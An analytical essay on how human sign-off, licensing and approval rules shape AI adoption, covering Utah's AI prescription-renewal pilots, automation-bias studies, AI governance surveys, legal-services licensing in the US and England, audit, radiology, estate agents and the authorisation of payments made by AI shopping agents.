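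Utah is stricter with a third company, Legion Health, which uses AI to renew psychiatric prescriptions. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, physicians must agree with Legion's AI in more than 98 per cent of the first 250 cases and more than 99 per cent of the next 1,000. Doctronic's contract lists agreement with physicians as a benchmark but sets no minimum rate. Doctronic's AI would have missed Legion's 98 per cent requirement, even on the more generous count.

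Doctronic was still in the first stage after seven months, which is surprisingly slow for the contract's threshold of 250 patients. But Axios and Nonalgorithmic both describe the threshold as 250 in each group of medicines, and the contract lists nine classes of drugs. If those are the groups, physicians must approve up to 2,250 prescriptions in advance. The AI completed fewer than 600 of the 2,317 requests made from January to September, according to state data obtained by the Utah Investigative Journalism Project and cited by Nonalgorithmic. At that rate, completing 2,250 prescriptions would take nearly three years, and the contract runs for one.

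It isn't clear why so few requests were completed when the AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of the cases it assessed. Some patients may have dropped out or failed the identity and prescription checks that come first.

Doctronic remains in the first stage because it has few patients and the state requires consistent safety before relaxing the review. The reviewers' workload can hardly explain the slow progress, since the 2,317 requests come to between eight and nine a day, or about 35 minutes of reading at four minutes each.

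The escalated cases also limit how much physician time the later stages can save. Suppose a physician needs ten minutes for each of the 28 cases in 100 that the AI passes on, and four minutes for each of the 72 that it recommends for renewal. The first stage then takes 568 minutes. Once physicians read only a tenth of the recommended renewals, the total falls to 309 minutes. Reading 90 per cent fewer of those renewals therefore saves only 46 per cent of the physicians' time, and the escalated cases take up nine tenths of what remains. To save much more, Doctronic would have to escalate fewer cases. Its co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. Commenting on overcaution, the state said "we aren't rushing to see that happen".

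### How many errors does a check catch?

A short first stage can't rule out rare mistakes. If physicians find no serious errors in 100 cases, the true rate could still be as high as 3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. If they find none in 250 cases, it could still be as high as 1.2 per cent.

Physicians who check only a weekly sample can also take a long time to find a new fault. Suppose an update makes one prescription in 100 wrong, Nolla treats 200 patients a week, and physicians read 20 of those cases. They would have an 18 per cent chance of seeing a faulty prescription each week and would need five or six weeks on average to find one. By then, about 11 patients would have received a wrong prescription. TechTarget reports a related worry from Michelle Mello, a professor of health law at Stanford, that once a system is in use, its vendor may be able to change it substantially without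 the scrutiny it faced at the start.

Approving every prescription in advance would stop such errors sooner, provided the physician noticed them. Experiments suggest that people often don't. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali, Khawaja and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI and learned that such systems make mistakes. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and was free to use or ignore recommendations from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73 per cent on average, compared with 85 per cent for the doctors whose recommendations were all correct.

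This tendency to accept a machine's output too readily is called automation bias. The trial was small, and written cases leave out much that a doctor would notice in a patient. But half of the second group's cases contained an error, which should have given those doctors good reason to be suspicious. A Doctronic reviewer has much less reason, because at least one physician endorsed the AI's recommendation in 97 per cent of renewals. The reviewer therefore reads about 30 acceptable recommendations for each doubtful one.

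Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, found the same tendency outside medicine. They gave 1,372 people reasoning puzzles with a tempting wrong answer, and an AI assistant whose accuracy the researchers controlled. In the first of three experiments, people scored 25 percentage points higher than they would have alone when the assistant was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Paying people for correct answers and giving them feedback did not eliminate the pattern.

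On those numbers, people with AI assistance do better on average than people without it as long as the AI is right more than 37.5 per cent of the time. But a human check is meant to catch the AI's errors, and when the AI was wrong, people did worse than if they had never seen its answer.

The best-known experiment found that AI saved no time when people had to check its work. Becker, Rush, Barnes and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, followed 16 programmers through 246 tasks on software projects they knew well. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. The programmers took 19 per cent longer when they could use it. They accepted fewer than 44 per cent of the AI's suggestions and spent about 9 per cent of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output.

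Coding tools have improved so much since early 2025 that the slowdown finding is out of date, but the programmers' misjudgement is probably more lasting. They had expected AI to save them 24 per cent of their time, and after finishing they still believed it had saved 20 per cent. If people can be this wrong about work they have just done, estimates of time saved net of checking need to come from timing the work.

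Lawyers who check AI drafts and radiologists who read scans alongside AI have professional duties of their own, which affect how they check.

### When the signature outlives the check

A physician who must sign 40 renewals in an eight-hour day can spend 12 minutes on each. At 480 renewals, that falls to one minute, and at 4,800, to six seconds. The signatures are all equally valid, because the law has no simple way to require attention as well as a signature. Regulators usually can't tell from the file how long the signer spent on it.

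An employer that wants more output only has to let reviewers spend less time reading each draft. A reviewer may not object, because after several hundred sound drafts in a row, they have good reason to expect the next one to be sound. Bartolucci and Vivo's model, in which a busy reviewer passes low-risk drafts unread, also predicts less reading, even when the reviewer isn't careless.

This was happening before AI. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026) acknowledged that clinicians often approve ordinary renewals from a queue with limited individual review. Doctronic, which had an obvious interest in saying so, made the same point in its proposal to the state.

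The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected to the Doctronic pilot in a letter of 20 April 2026, complaining that it had learned of the agreement only after it was made. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter. They argued that a prescription renewal calls for a fresh look at the dose, side effects and interactions, and asked the state to suspend the pilot.

They may be right about what a renewal should involve, but the ordinary process may not provide it. A chatbot that asks every patient about side effects, allergies and other drugs may be checking more than a doctor who works through a list of renewals at the end of the day. The pilot's published data don't include how many harmful renewals get through in ordinary practice, which one would need to know to compare the two.

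Utah refused to suspend the pilot, telling the board in the Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a licensed physician was reviewing every refill decision. This was true in April, but the defense relies on a check that the pilot is designed to remove.

Doctronic's contract also allows a prescription to carry the name of a professional who has not read it. The state promises not to enforce its rules on unprofessional conduct against a provider who works for Doctronic, relies on the AI, has no direct contact with the patient and serves only as the "named prescriber". The licensing division will therefore not discipline that provider for leaving the prescription unread.

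A signature like this can still be useful if it shows an injured patient whom to sue. Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) notes that the doctor who signs a prescription is normally responsible for any harm. Mello told Marketplace that it is unclear whether the company behind an AI has the same responsibility, because courts have hardly had to consider the question. Doctronic says it has malpractice insurance for its AI, and its contract leaves patients' legal remedies in place. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's contract with Nolla, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), goes further and forbids the company to disclaim liability in its terms of service.

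Making a company liable for its AI's mistakes may protect patients better than a person's six-second check. The company then has a reason to prevent mistakes, and it can look for patterns across thousands of cases, more than any single reviewer sees. But this protection depends on patients discovering the harm and proving its cause, which is hard when a medicine only works less well than another would have.

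A legislature that wants people to keep checking the AI's work could set a requirement based on the errors they catch, which are easier to measure than their attention. A company could insert known errors into its reviewers' queue, as Qazi and colleagues did in their trial, and report how many the reviewers catch. This would slow approvals down again, since reviewers who kept missing errors would have to read more carefully or read fewer cases. If the rule requires only a signature, it delays approvals less and protects people less, at about the same rate, as reviewers spend less time reading.

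### Reviews inside companies

Companies also impose their own approval requirements, and a committee or risk officer often has to agree before a department may use a new AI system. Most of the evidence on how much this slows companies down comes from surveys by firms with something to sell. EconoTimes' *AI Governance Reviews Slow Projects as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace* brings together four of these surveys.

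In a survey of 1,200 senior decision-makers at organisations with revenue of at least $100 million, 96 per cent said governance requirements had slowed or complicated at least one AI initiative in the previous year. OneTrust, which sells software for managing AI governance, conducted the survey with Sapio Research in June and July 2026.

"At least one" is a very low bar for a large organisation. Suppose a company starts 30 AI projects in a year and each has a one in ten chance of running into trouble with governance. The chance that at least one does is 96 per cent. The survey result could therefore be true even if reviews leave nine projects in ten alone. The survey also counts projects that a review merely "complicated", and it does not report how many days were lost.

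IBM's Institute for Business Value, with Oxford Economics, surveyed 2,000 technology executives between January and April 2026. Of these, 77 per cent said that AI adoption was outpacing their organisation's ability to govern it, and 70 per cent said that business teams were deploying technology faster than the IT department could track.

Both results can be true, since reviews can delay some projects while others bypass them. In OneTrust's survey, 33 per cent of respondents had seen employees use unapproved AI because approved tools or processes weren't available quickly enough. Both companies also have a commercial interest in their results, since OneTrust can offer customers faster reviews and IBM sells software that tracks AI systems.

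The accounting firms EY and KPMG, which sell advice on managing AI, ran the other two surveys. KPMG found that organisations that built governance into their everyday decisions performed better, but as EconoTimes points out, the survey did not establish that governance was the cause. Good management may explain both the governance and the performance.

EY's survey was the smallest, with 202 senior AI executives, but its main result is harder to explain as a sales pitch for governance, because it shows companies ignoring the policies they have. Of the organisations, 98 per cent had formal AI governance policies, and 47 per cent had bypassed their own process for an urgent deployment. A company can waive its own review for an urgent project, which a hospital can't do with a state's prescribing law. The company has the strongest reason to waive the review when it would take the most time.

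## Work that only licensed professionals may do

Prescribing is one of many jobs that the law reserves for licensed professionals. A licence usually combines several rules, and each affects the speed of change differently:

- **Who may do the work.** In most US states a software company risks prosecution if it sells legal advice to the public, however good the software is. It can still sell the software to lawyers, who then decide how fast to use it.
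- **Who may own the firm.** Most states let only lawyers own a law firm, so a technology company can't buy one and rebuild it around AI.
- **Who must sign.** Output depends on how many signatures licensed people can give, but one signature may cover very little or a great deal. A doctor signs for one prescription, an auditor for a company's whole year.
- **Who is liable.** A professional who has to answer for an AI's mistakes may prefer not to use it at all.

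American law has all four rules. In *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper*, Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) apply the "AI as Normal Technology" approach to American law and argue that better AI won't by itself make it cheaper for people to get what they want from the law, such as a settled dispute or a protected right. They describe three bottlenecks: rules on practice and ownership keep AI services from the public, opponents who both have AI make more work for each other, and judges and lawyers can read only so fast.

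Of these, only the rules on who may practice law and who may own law firms are entirely approval requirements. Opposing sides in a legal dispute would still make work for each other if nobody needed a license. A court needs a human judge, but the law doesn't require people to read a contract before they sign it.

### Who may give legal advice

Unauthorised practice of law means applying legal knowledge to somebody's particular circumstances without a lawyer's licence. In some states it is a felony.

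Curl and colleagues use debt collection to illustrate the harm the ban does. Creditors filed about 4 million debt lawsuits in 2013, up from 1.7 million in 1993, and more than 70 per cent of defendants lose because they never respond. Many of the suits have no merit. New York offers a tick-box form for responding, but one of the boxes concerns "laches", a defence that the other side waited too long to sue. The non-profit Upsolve trained volunteers to help people with the form and asked a federal court to rule that the First Amendment protected this. It won an injunction in 2022 but lost it on appeal in 2025, because the appeal judges held that the lower court had applied the wrong test. That left it unclear whether volunteers may give this help, and an AI system that did the same job would face at least as much legal uncertainty.

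LegalZoom, which sells automated legal documents, has faced such doubts for longer. Customers sued it in Missouri in 2011, and it compensated them and changed its business model. North Carolina's bar imposed conditions on it in 2015. Trademark lawyers in California sued it in 2017, and a plaintiff in New Jersey brought a class action in 2024. Curl and colleagues present this history as a deterrent to innovation, and it probably is one for a start-up that can't afford lawyers. The ban raised LegalZoom's operating costs and restricted what it could offer, but the company stayed in business throughout.

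Lawyers disagree about whether the ban on practising law without a licence covers AI. Some argue that software isn't a "person" who can exercise legal judgement, or that it only provides information, like a printed guide to court procedure. New York's bar association has warned that chatbots "hover on the line". A court or legislature will have to settle the question, however much the software improves.

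States could also license a cheaper tier of legal provider below the lawyer. Seven have done so, and ten more are considering it. The federal appeals judge Stephanos Bibas (2025), in *Lawyers' Monopoly and the Promises of AI*, compares these providers to nurse practitioners, who do some of the work that once needed a doctor. Bibas thinks the early American versions may have demanded too much training, and that they allow too narrow a range of work to help many people. With good AI software, such a provider might handle most divorces, but every case would still involve a licensed person.

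### Who may own a law firm

Ownership rules may matter more for small firms, though they seem less directly related to AI. Curl and colleagues cite a 2017 study by the legal software company Clio, which found that in an eight-hour day lawyers did 2.3 hours of billable work, billed for 1.9 hours and collected payment for 1.6. They spent the rest of the day finding clients, doing administrative work and chasing payment. At $260 an hour, the 1.6 paid hours come to $52 for each hour of the day, and Curl and colleagues estimate that the lawyer effectively received $25 to $40.

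By Amdahl's law, if AI did all of a lawyer's billable work instantly, the day's work would still take 5.7 hours, so the lawyer could serve only 1.4 times as many clients. If AI instead did all the non-billable work instantly, the lawyer could serve nearly 3.5 times as many. None of the non-billable work requires a law licence. A large company with central billing and marketing could already do much of it more cheaply, but most states bar such a company from owning the law firm or sharing its fees.

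Two states have loosened these rules. Utah opened a regulatory sandbox for legal services in 2020, which covers the rules on unauthorised practice and legal ethics, according to the legal reform institute IAALS. Arizona went further in 2021 and abolished its restrictions on ownership and fee-sharing. Firms there with non-lawyer owners apply for a licence as an "alternative business structure", and a committee reviews each application and advises the state's Supreme Court. When the accounting firm KPMG applied, the committee recommended approval on condition that the new firm's compliance lawyer audit its procedures twice a year, according to the Arizona Supreme Court's *Administrative Order No. 2025-43* (2025). Under this arrangement, KPMG's law firm needs permission only once, followed by periodic checks, and can take any number of clients.

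The two states then moved in opposite directions:

| | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised firms in Arizona | 19 | 136 |
| Authorised firms in Utah | 39 | 11 |

Lawyers and business groups petitioned both Supreme Courts to restrict the schemes. Arizona's court refused, while Utah's raised the requirements for entry, even though the office running the sandbox had received only 20 complaints in total. Firms in both states had access to the same software, so the difference in numbers is a fairly clean measure of the effect of regulation.

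It measures permissions, though, and is little guide to prices. By April 2026 Arizona had approved more than 150 applications, The Washington Times (2026) reported, and investors had arrived in large numbers. Many seem more interested in mass injury claims than in affordable divorces. The Arizona Republic found that many licensees worked more like call centres, advertising for clients and passing them to lawyers in other states, and that 10 per cent of licensees had been accused of mishandling cases, misleading clients or fraud. A Stanford report from 2025 had counted only two firms in official disciplinary proceedings. Accusations can be unfounded, and a regulator that rarely acts will bring few proceedings, so the true extent of misconduct could lie anywhere between those figures.

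Arizona's courts responded in March 2026 by requiring the firms to provide legal services themselves instead of only making referrals, and to do at least some of their business with people in Arizona (Bloomberg Law, *Arizona ABS Law Firms Face New Limits on Out-of-State Business*, 2026).

Other states have made expansion harder. California has banned fee-sharing with such firms since January 2026, and under a Texas ethics opinion, lawyers should not practise with them. On 2 October 2026, Tennessee's Supreme Court kept its ban but left room to reconsider, as Akers reported in *Tennessee Supreme Court denies private equity ownership of law firms*. Washington State's bar, however, approved a pilot. Because each state decides separately, a company that wants to build one national, AI-based law firm needs about 50 approvals.

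### The English comparison

England restricts a narrower range of legal work. The Legal Services Act 2007 reserves a short list of activities to authorised people, including conducting litigation and speaking for a client in most courts. Legal advice isn't on the list, so anyone may sell it.

Unregulated companies in the UK use AI to provide legal help, and ministers approve of this. In late November 2026 the government gave four examples of companies using AI to widen access to justice, and three of them were unregulated, as Rose (2026) reported in *Government highlights unregulated firms aiding justice with AI*. One of the three, Contend, has an AI assistant that explains people's rights and helps them prepare documents. A company offering the same service in an American state could face a lawsuit like the one against LegalZoom.

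Garfield.Law needed permission because it conducts litigation. It helps businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court. The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) authorised it in spring 2025 as the first law firm in England and Wales to provide its services purely through AI. Under the SRA's conditions, the system may not propose case law, because language models are prone to inventing cases, and the client must approve every step. Named solicitors are accountable for everything the system produces, and the firm must carry insurance.

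Garfield's co-founder Philip Young told Thomas (2026), in *Future of law*, that a lawyer also checks each document a language model has written. Young said that the lawyer rarely changes anything, and that the human check "might be more a risk factor than a benefit". Young has an obvious interest in dropping the check, and rare corrections don't show that it is useless, since a reviewer who has stopped reading closely also makes few corrections.

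By June 2026 Garfield, an AI law firm, had handled more than 600 claims and helped recover nearly £500,000, according to Bar & Bench's *In a first, AI law firm helps HR consultant win trial*. It had also won its first trial, a claim for £7,000 in unpaid fees against a company represented by solicitors and a barrister. The client paid about £400 in AI fees. Garfield prepared the documents and four witness statements, then instructed a human barrister for the three-hour hearing.

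That is a very good price for a contested claim. But 600 claims in a little over a year is about 11 a week, which one lawyer could check without much difficulty. Neither the SRA nor the checking appears to be keeping Garfield small. The reason may be that most businesses with unpaid invoices haven't heard of it.

LawFairy, the second technology-only law firm regulated by the SRA, uses fixed rules to assess which of more than 70 immigration routes fits an applicant, and generative AI only for the interface. An assessment costs £149. *First satisfied client for groundbreaking technology-only law firm* (Rose, 2026) describes its first completed consumer case, in which a Swiss applicant learned that an adviser had chosen the wrong visa category. LawFairy found the right one and passed the applicant to a human solicitor the same day. The software replaced the first consultation, but the solicitor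 still did the work that needed judgement, finding further problems and getting the visa approved.

More AI-based firms have followed. Conclusive Legal, which offers fixed-price litigation and calls itself "human first", opened on 24 November 2026, according to Legal Futures' *AI-native litigation firm goes live after SRA approval* (2026). Rose (2026) reports in *AI-native startup looking to "redesign how a law firm works"* that a commercial law start-up had worked with over 150 clients in its first six months. These look closer to ordinary firms with very good software than to Garfield. All of them keep a solicitor answerable for the work. The Law Society, the solicitors' professional body, restated this duty in October 2026, according to Law360's *Lawyers Can't Shift Blame For AI Errors, Law Society Warns*.

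### When both sides have AI

Curl and colleagues argue that litigation could stay expensive even if every licensing rule disappeared, because a client needs a better brief than the opponent's. If AI lets each side write ten times as much, both have ten times as much to answer and neither gains an advantage.

A standard economic model of contests, which goes back to Gordon Tullock, makes this precise. Two sides fight over a sum V. One produces x units of legal work and the other y, each unit costs c, and the first side's chance of winning is x/(x+y). The first side chooses x to maximise

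$$V\,\frac{x}{x+y}-cx$$

Producing another unit is worthwhile until its cost equals what it adds to the expected winnings, which happens when Vy/(x+y)² = c. If the two sides are alike, x = y, and each ends up spending

$$cx=\frac{V}{4}$$

The amount each side spends does not depend on the cost of a brief. In a dispute over $1 million, each side spends $250,000, which buys 25 briefs at $10,000 each or 2,500 at $100 each.

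Real litigants can spend even more. Curl and colleagues cite a 2017 survey in which patent cases worth less than $1 million typically cost each side $500,000.

Their main historical evidence is discovery, the stage of an American lawsuit at which each side must hand over relevant documents. The side that requests documents doesn't pay to find them, so it can raise its opponent's costs by asking for more, and the opponent can bury the useful documents among thousands of others. Computers made documents much easier to search but also greatly increased their number. Discovery still accounts for a third to a half of the costs of cases that use it. One association of defence lawyers estimated that the parties produce over 1,000 pages for every page shown at trial.

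The best figures on total cost come from Fortune 200 companies, whose average spending on large cases rose from $66 million per company in 2000 to $115 million in 2008. That is an increase of 74 per cent, or roughly 40 per cent after adjusting for US inflation. Big companies and their lawyers have an interest in making discovery look wasteful. The main limitation, however, is that nobody knows what the companies would have spent without computers, and Curl and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence can't establish cause. It does show that search technology can improve greatly without litigation getting cheaper.

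Merger agreements also grew, from 35 pages in 1996 to 88 in 2016. The law professor John Coates thinks the additional pages deal with real new risks. If so, clients benefited from them.

The arms-race argument doesn't apply to all legal work. Writing a will involves no opponent. Courts often limit the length of filings, and small-claims rules leave little room for 2,500 briefs. A defendant who never responds to a debt suit isn't in an arms race, and a single competent response could change the result.

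AI can also spread quickly through an industry without lowering its prices. An arms race gives every law firm a strong reason to adopt AI quickly, because a firm without it would lose to firms that have it. If Curl and colleagues are right, litigation could be one of the first parts of the economy to use AI heavily, even though its prices would fall later than almost anywhere else.

### Judges who read at human speed

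All these filings eventually reach a judge. The legal scholar Yonathan Arbel, whom Curl and colleagues cite, predicts that AI will increase the volume of litigation two- to fivefold. Article III of the US Constitution, which sets up the federal courts, probably requires human judges, so firms could not automate the judge's sign-off on each case. Arbel calculates that even moving all $2.7 billion of civil legal aid funding to the courts would raise their capacity by at most 30 per cent.

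There is now some evidence on whether AI is leading more people to sue without a lawyer. Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, examined about 2.8 million federal civil cases filed between the 2008 and 2025 fiscal years, excluding prisoners' petitions. Plaintiffs without a lawyer brought 11.33 per cent of cases before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and 16.94 per cent afterwards, reaching 22.3 per cent by the last quarter studied. The share had been almost flat before the release, and the increase remained after controlling for the pandemic, the district and the type of case.

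But courts received an average of 37,765 cases in total each quarter after ChatGPT's release, only 2.9 per cent more than before. Cases from people without lawyers rose by 55 per cent, while those from people with lawyers fell slightly. The total came nowhere near doubling, though the trend was still steepening when the data ended.

Cohen-Sasson also looked for signs of AI in the text of complaints from two large categories, civil rights and "other statutory" cases. After subtracting the rate of false alarms before ChatGPT, about 14 per cent of complaints that plaintiffs had written without a court template showed such signs. These complaints cited more authorities than the others, but courts dismissed 61.1 per cent of them, compared with 53.6 per cent of the rest. Courts also tended to end these cases earlier.

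The early dismissals don't prove that AI harmed anybody's case, because people with weak claims that no lawyer would take on may be the most likely to try a chatbot. A case dismissed early takes less of a judge's time than one that goes to trial, but somebody still has to read a polished, heavily cited complaint to discover that it has no merit.

State courts have already faced something similar with debt cases, and some coped by reading less. Curl and colleagues describe courts that handed cases to assistants or ran "judgeless courtrooms" with loose standards of evidence. As with the busy doctor's renewals, these courts still issued official decisions but gave them much less attention.

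How quickly courts decide cases also depends on procedure. Bibas cites a study of a California county whose small claims court handled around 5,000 cases a year in one courtroom, or about 20 per working day, with an average of 57 days from complaint to trial. Federal cases usually take years to reach trial. Both courts have human judges, so most of the difference must come from what the rules let the parties do before the judge decides. A legislature could make justice much faster by moving more disputes to simple procedures, without any AI judges.

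Outside court, the time people need to read documents is a much weaker limit on speed. Curl and colleagues say that companies will still need time to understand the contracts AI drafts for them, but concede that people already agree to privacy policies without reading them. They argue that human involvement is worth keeping and acknowledge that this is a value judgement, which a company in a hurry may not share.

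### The auditor's signature

An audit must be signed, but the signature slows the work very little. A company listed on a US stock exchange must publish accounts with an opinion from an independent, registered accounting firm. The firm signs the opinion and must disclose which partner led the audit. In the UK, the lead partner signs in their own name. Bookkeeping and most consulting need no such opinion.

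Audit firms are allowed to automate much of the work that a partner signs off. They use software to check every ledger entry for anomalies, where staff once tested a sample, and AI to extract terms from contracts, match invoices to payments and draft working papers. The partner has to supervise this work and have enough evidence for the opinion, but doesn't have to approve each transaction. Suppose an audit takes 5,000 hours, including 200 of the partner's time. If machines did all the rest, the audit would need only 4 per cent of the current human hours. Automation can't go nearly as far in prescribing, where each signature covers a single case.

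The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that KPMG had pressed its own auditor, Grant Thornton, to pass on savings from AI. KPMG's international arm paid $357,000 for its 2025 audit, down 14 per cent from $416,000. As an audit firm, KPMG knows far better than most clients what the work should cost, so this one case is weak evidence about fees in general.

Firms may be changing their hiring faster than their fees. Business Insider reported in August 2025 that PwC planned to cut entry-level hiring in the US by about a third over three years, partly because of AI and the movement of work to cheaper countries. Licensing protects the partner who signs much more than the graduates who used to check invoices. Firms also draw their future partners from these graduates, so those that hire too few could be short of people qualified to sign in ten or fifteen years.

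In June 2025 the UK's Financial Reporting Council found that the largest firms weren't formally measuring how their automated tools affected audit quality, so it is unclear whether the tools have made audits any better.

### Many permissions for radiology, and more radiologists

In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because AI would soon read scans better than they did. Regulatory permission was less of an obstacle than one might have expected. By July 2025 the Food and Drug Administration had authorised about 1,250 medical devices that use AI, roughly three quarters of them for radiology.

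Use of AI in radiology lagged well behind. In a 2024 survey by the European Society of Radiology, 48 per cent of respondents were using AI, up from 20 per cent in 2018. Radiologists also remained in high demand. Deena Mousa reported in the magazine Works in Progress in September 2025 that American training programmes had offered a record 1,208 radiology positions that year, 4 per cent more than the year before. Average pay was $520,000, up 48 per cent since 2015, and vacancy rates were at record levels.

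One reason is that an authorised device typically does one narrow task, such as flagging a possible stroke, while a radiologist has to report on everything in the scan. Another is that a doctor must usually still sign each report, even after the regulator has authorised the device. American law, for example, requires a qualified physician to interpret every mammogram.

Reading scans is also only part of a radiologist's job. Mousa cites a study in which it took up 36 per cent of radiologists' time, and the rest went on tasks such as talking to other doctors and supervising examinations. If reading took no time at all, such a radiologist would be only about 1.6 times as productive. Hospitals have more scans to read every year and could easily use the extra capacity.

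It is hard to say how much the signature matters here, because the narrow devices would have needed a radiologist anyway. A Swedish trial of breast screening gives a better idea. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram there, but when AI sorted the cases, one was enough for most women. The number of readings fell by 44 per cent, with no loss in the number of cancers found. AI could replace much of the second reading, but at least one radiologist still read every mammogram.

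Most of these employment figures date from 2025. AI that can report on a whole scan would remove the first reason for radiologists' success, and their signature would then matter much more than it has so far.

### Estate agents and the force of habit

American estate agents need a licence to represent other people for pay, but no general law requires buyers or sellers to hire an agent. Commissions were traditionally 5 to 6 per cent of the price, shared between the seller's agent and the buyer's. They depended on custom and on a private rule that sellers who advertised on the main listing services had to offer to pay the buyer's agent. This gave buyers little reason to look for a cheaper agent.

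In 2024 the National Association of Realtors agreed to pay $418 million to settle lawsuits over the rule. On 17 August 2024 its listing services stopped carrying offers of payment to buyers' agents, and buyers have since had to sign an agreement about their agent's fee before touring a house. Some analysts had expected commissions to fall by a quarter or more.

The average buyer's agent's commission barely moved. The brokerage Redfin put it at 2.36 per cent in the third quarter of 2024, when the change took effect, and at 2.42 per cent a year later, an increase of $240 on a $400,000 house.

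The settlement left the licensing laws in place, so it isn't evidence of what would happen without them, but it does show that abolishing a rule doesn't necessarily change what people do. Buyers may find it awkward to haggle with someone they need, and sellers may keep paying the buyer's agent because they fear agents will otherwise avoid their house. This supports Loeber's view that inertia protects agents' jobs, and weakens the idea that the industry's control over its rules explains most of that protection.

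Homeowners have always been allowed to sell without an agent. According to the National Association of Realtors, only 5 per cent of sellers did so in 2025, the lowest share it had ever recorded. Companies need no regulator's permission to offer these owners software that can price and advertise a house and negotiate its sale, but they have to persuade the other 95 per cent to try selling without an agent.

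## How a payment made by an AI agent gets authorised

An online payment needs the customer's approval, which normally takes a few seconds. The customer needs no qualification, whereas the person who signs off on legal or medical work usually needs a licence. Each customer approves their own payments, so payments don't queue for a single reviewer. Approval becomes a problem when a customer asks an AI agent to shop for them and isn't there to approve the payment.

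### From click to settlement

Suppose someone in London buys a pair of shoes online for £80 with a credit card. Five parties take part: the customer, the shop, the shop's payment provider, a card network such as Visa, and the bank that issued the card.

1. The customer picks the shoes, enters the card details and clicks "pay".
2. The shop's payment provider contacts the customer's bank through the card network.
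3. The bank asks the customer to prove who they are, typically with a fingerprint in its app.
4. The bank's software checks the credit limit, looks for signs of fraud and accepts or refuses the payment, all within a second or two.
5. The shop sends the shoes and collects its money, usually within a few days. The bank, the network and the payment provider each keep a fee.

The customer acts twice, to agree to the purchase and to prove their identity. Software does nearly everything else, including the bank's approval. Settlement takes the longest, though no one has to consent at that stage.

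The law expects the customer both to consent to a payment and to pass an identity check. The UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017 require explicit consent, as Payment Expert's *FCA eyes rule change as agentic AI comes to payments* (2026) points out. The identity check, known in UK and EU law as strong customer authentication, requires at least two of three things: something the customer knows, such as a PIN; something they have, such as a phone; and something they are, such as a fingerprint. For an online purchase, the customer must also see the amount and the payee, and the bank ties its approval to both. If the shop then raises the price to £85, the payment needs a new approval.

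American law has no equivalent rule. A US shop can usually charge a customer's saved card unless the bank's software flags the payment as suspicious.

### The same purchase with an agent

On Monday the customer tells an agent to buy the same shoes from any reputable shop as soon as they cost £80 or less. The agent finds them for £78 at 3am on Thursday. It can fill in the form and click "pay", but the bank sends an identity check to the customer's phone while the customer is asleep. Pinsent Masons' *What new rules for agentic AI in payments might look like* notes that an agent can't supply its user's fingerprint.

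The customer's consent is also less clear than before, because on Monday they knew neither the shop nor the exact price. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a report on AI for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), explains that payment rules assume a person decides at the moment of the transaction. When an agent makes the purchase days later, it can be unclear whether the purchase still falls within the authority the customer gave it.

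The shop and the bank also can't be sure whose agent is making the payment. The UK has no register of companies that run AI agents and no standard way to verify an agent's identity, so a shop can't reliably tell a real agent from an impostor. An agent that makes many purchases quickly also looks much like a thief using a stolen card, according to Freshfields' *Agentic AI in the payments chain* (2026). Once the bank accepts the payment, settlement works as it did before AI agents.

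The simplest solution is for the agent to fill the basket and wait for the customer to confirm. If confirming takes 20 seconds, a customer whose agent buys five things a week spends less than two minutes a week confirming purchases. The bigger problem is that an item may sell out while the customer is asleep. Confirming every purchase would be impractical for an agent that buys small pieces of data from other software 1,000 times a day, because it would take five and a half hours a day.

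### Ways to approve in advance

A customer can sometimes authenticate once and let the agent make later payments. Card networks are building systems for this that use tokens in place of the card number. The customer registers a card with the agent, proves their identity to the bank and sets limits, such as spending up to £80 on shoes before Friday. The network then issues a token that only that agent can use, and only within those limits. When the agent presents the token, software checks that the purchase meets them.

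It is unclear whether this satisfies the law. Solicitors Journal's *Agentic AI and the rewiring of payment regulation* says the arrangement could comply, but only if it meets the authentication rules in substance as well as in form. The difficulty is that the customer proved their identity before anybody knew the payee or the amount. According to Freshfields, no current rule explicitly covers authentication that a person doesn't start.

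Some existing exceptions have a firmer legal basis. Customers can ask their bank to put a shop on a list of trusted payees, after which payments to that shop need no check. Subscriptions for a fixed amount need a check only at the start. In a merchant-initiated payment, the customer authenticates when agreeing to the arrangement, and the shop collects the money later, as a hotel does for the minibar. The authentication rule doesn't apply to those later payments because it covers only payments that the customer starts. This kind of arrangement would suit a supermarket's own agent that restocks a customer's kitchen, but not an agent that buys from hundreds of shops, since the customer would need an arrangement with each.

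Small and low-risk payments can also be exempt from the check. The EU exempts online payments of up to €30, though the bank must check again after five such payments or once they add up to €100. A payment provider with a card fraud rate below 0.13 per cent can exempt payments of up to €100 that its software rates as low-risk, and at 0.01 per cent the limit rises to €500. The £78 shoe purchase might therefore go through at three in the morning without an identity check. The exemptions don't remove the need for the customer's consent, and the customer's bank can still insist on a check.

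| Route | When the customer must act | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Confirming each purchase | Every payment | The agent has to wait |
| Token with limits | Once per set of instructions | Unclear whether it satisfies the authentication rule |
| Trusted payee | Once per shop | No help with a new shop |
| Merchant-initiated payment | Once per shop | The shop has to start the payment |
| Small-payment exemption | At least every few payments | Low limits |
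| Low-risk exemption | Only if the bank insists | The agent can't count on it |
| Prepaid wallet | Once per top-up | Payments from the wallet may need their own check |

The ways to authorise an agent's payment that have the firmest legal basis involve a shop the customer already knows. Customers would gain most from an agent that can search every shop, but the law is least clear about payments made by such an agent.

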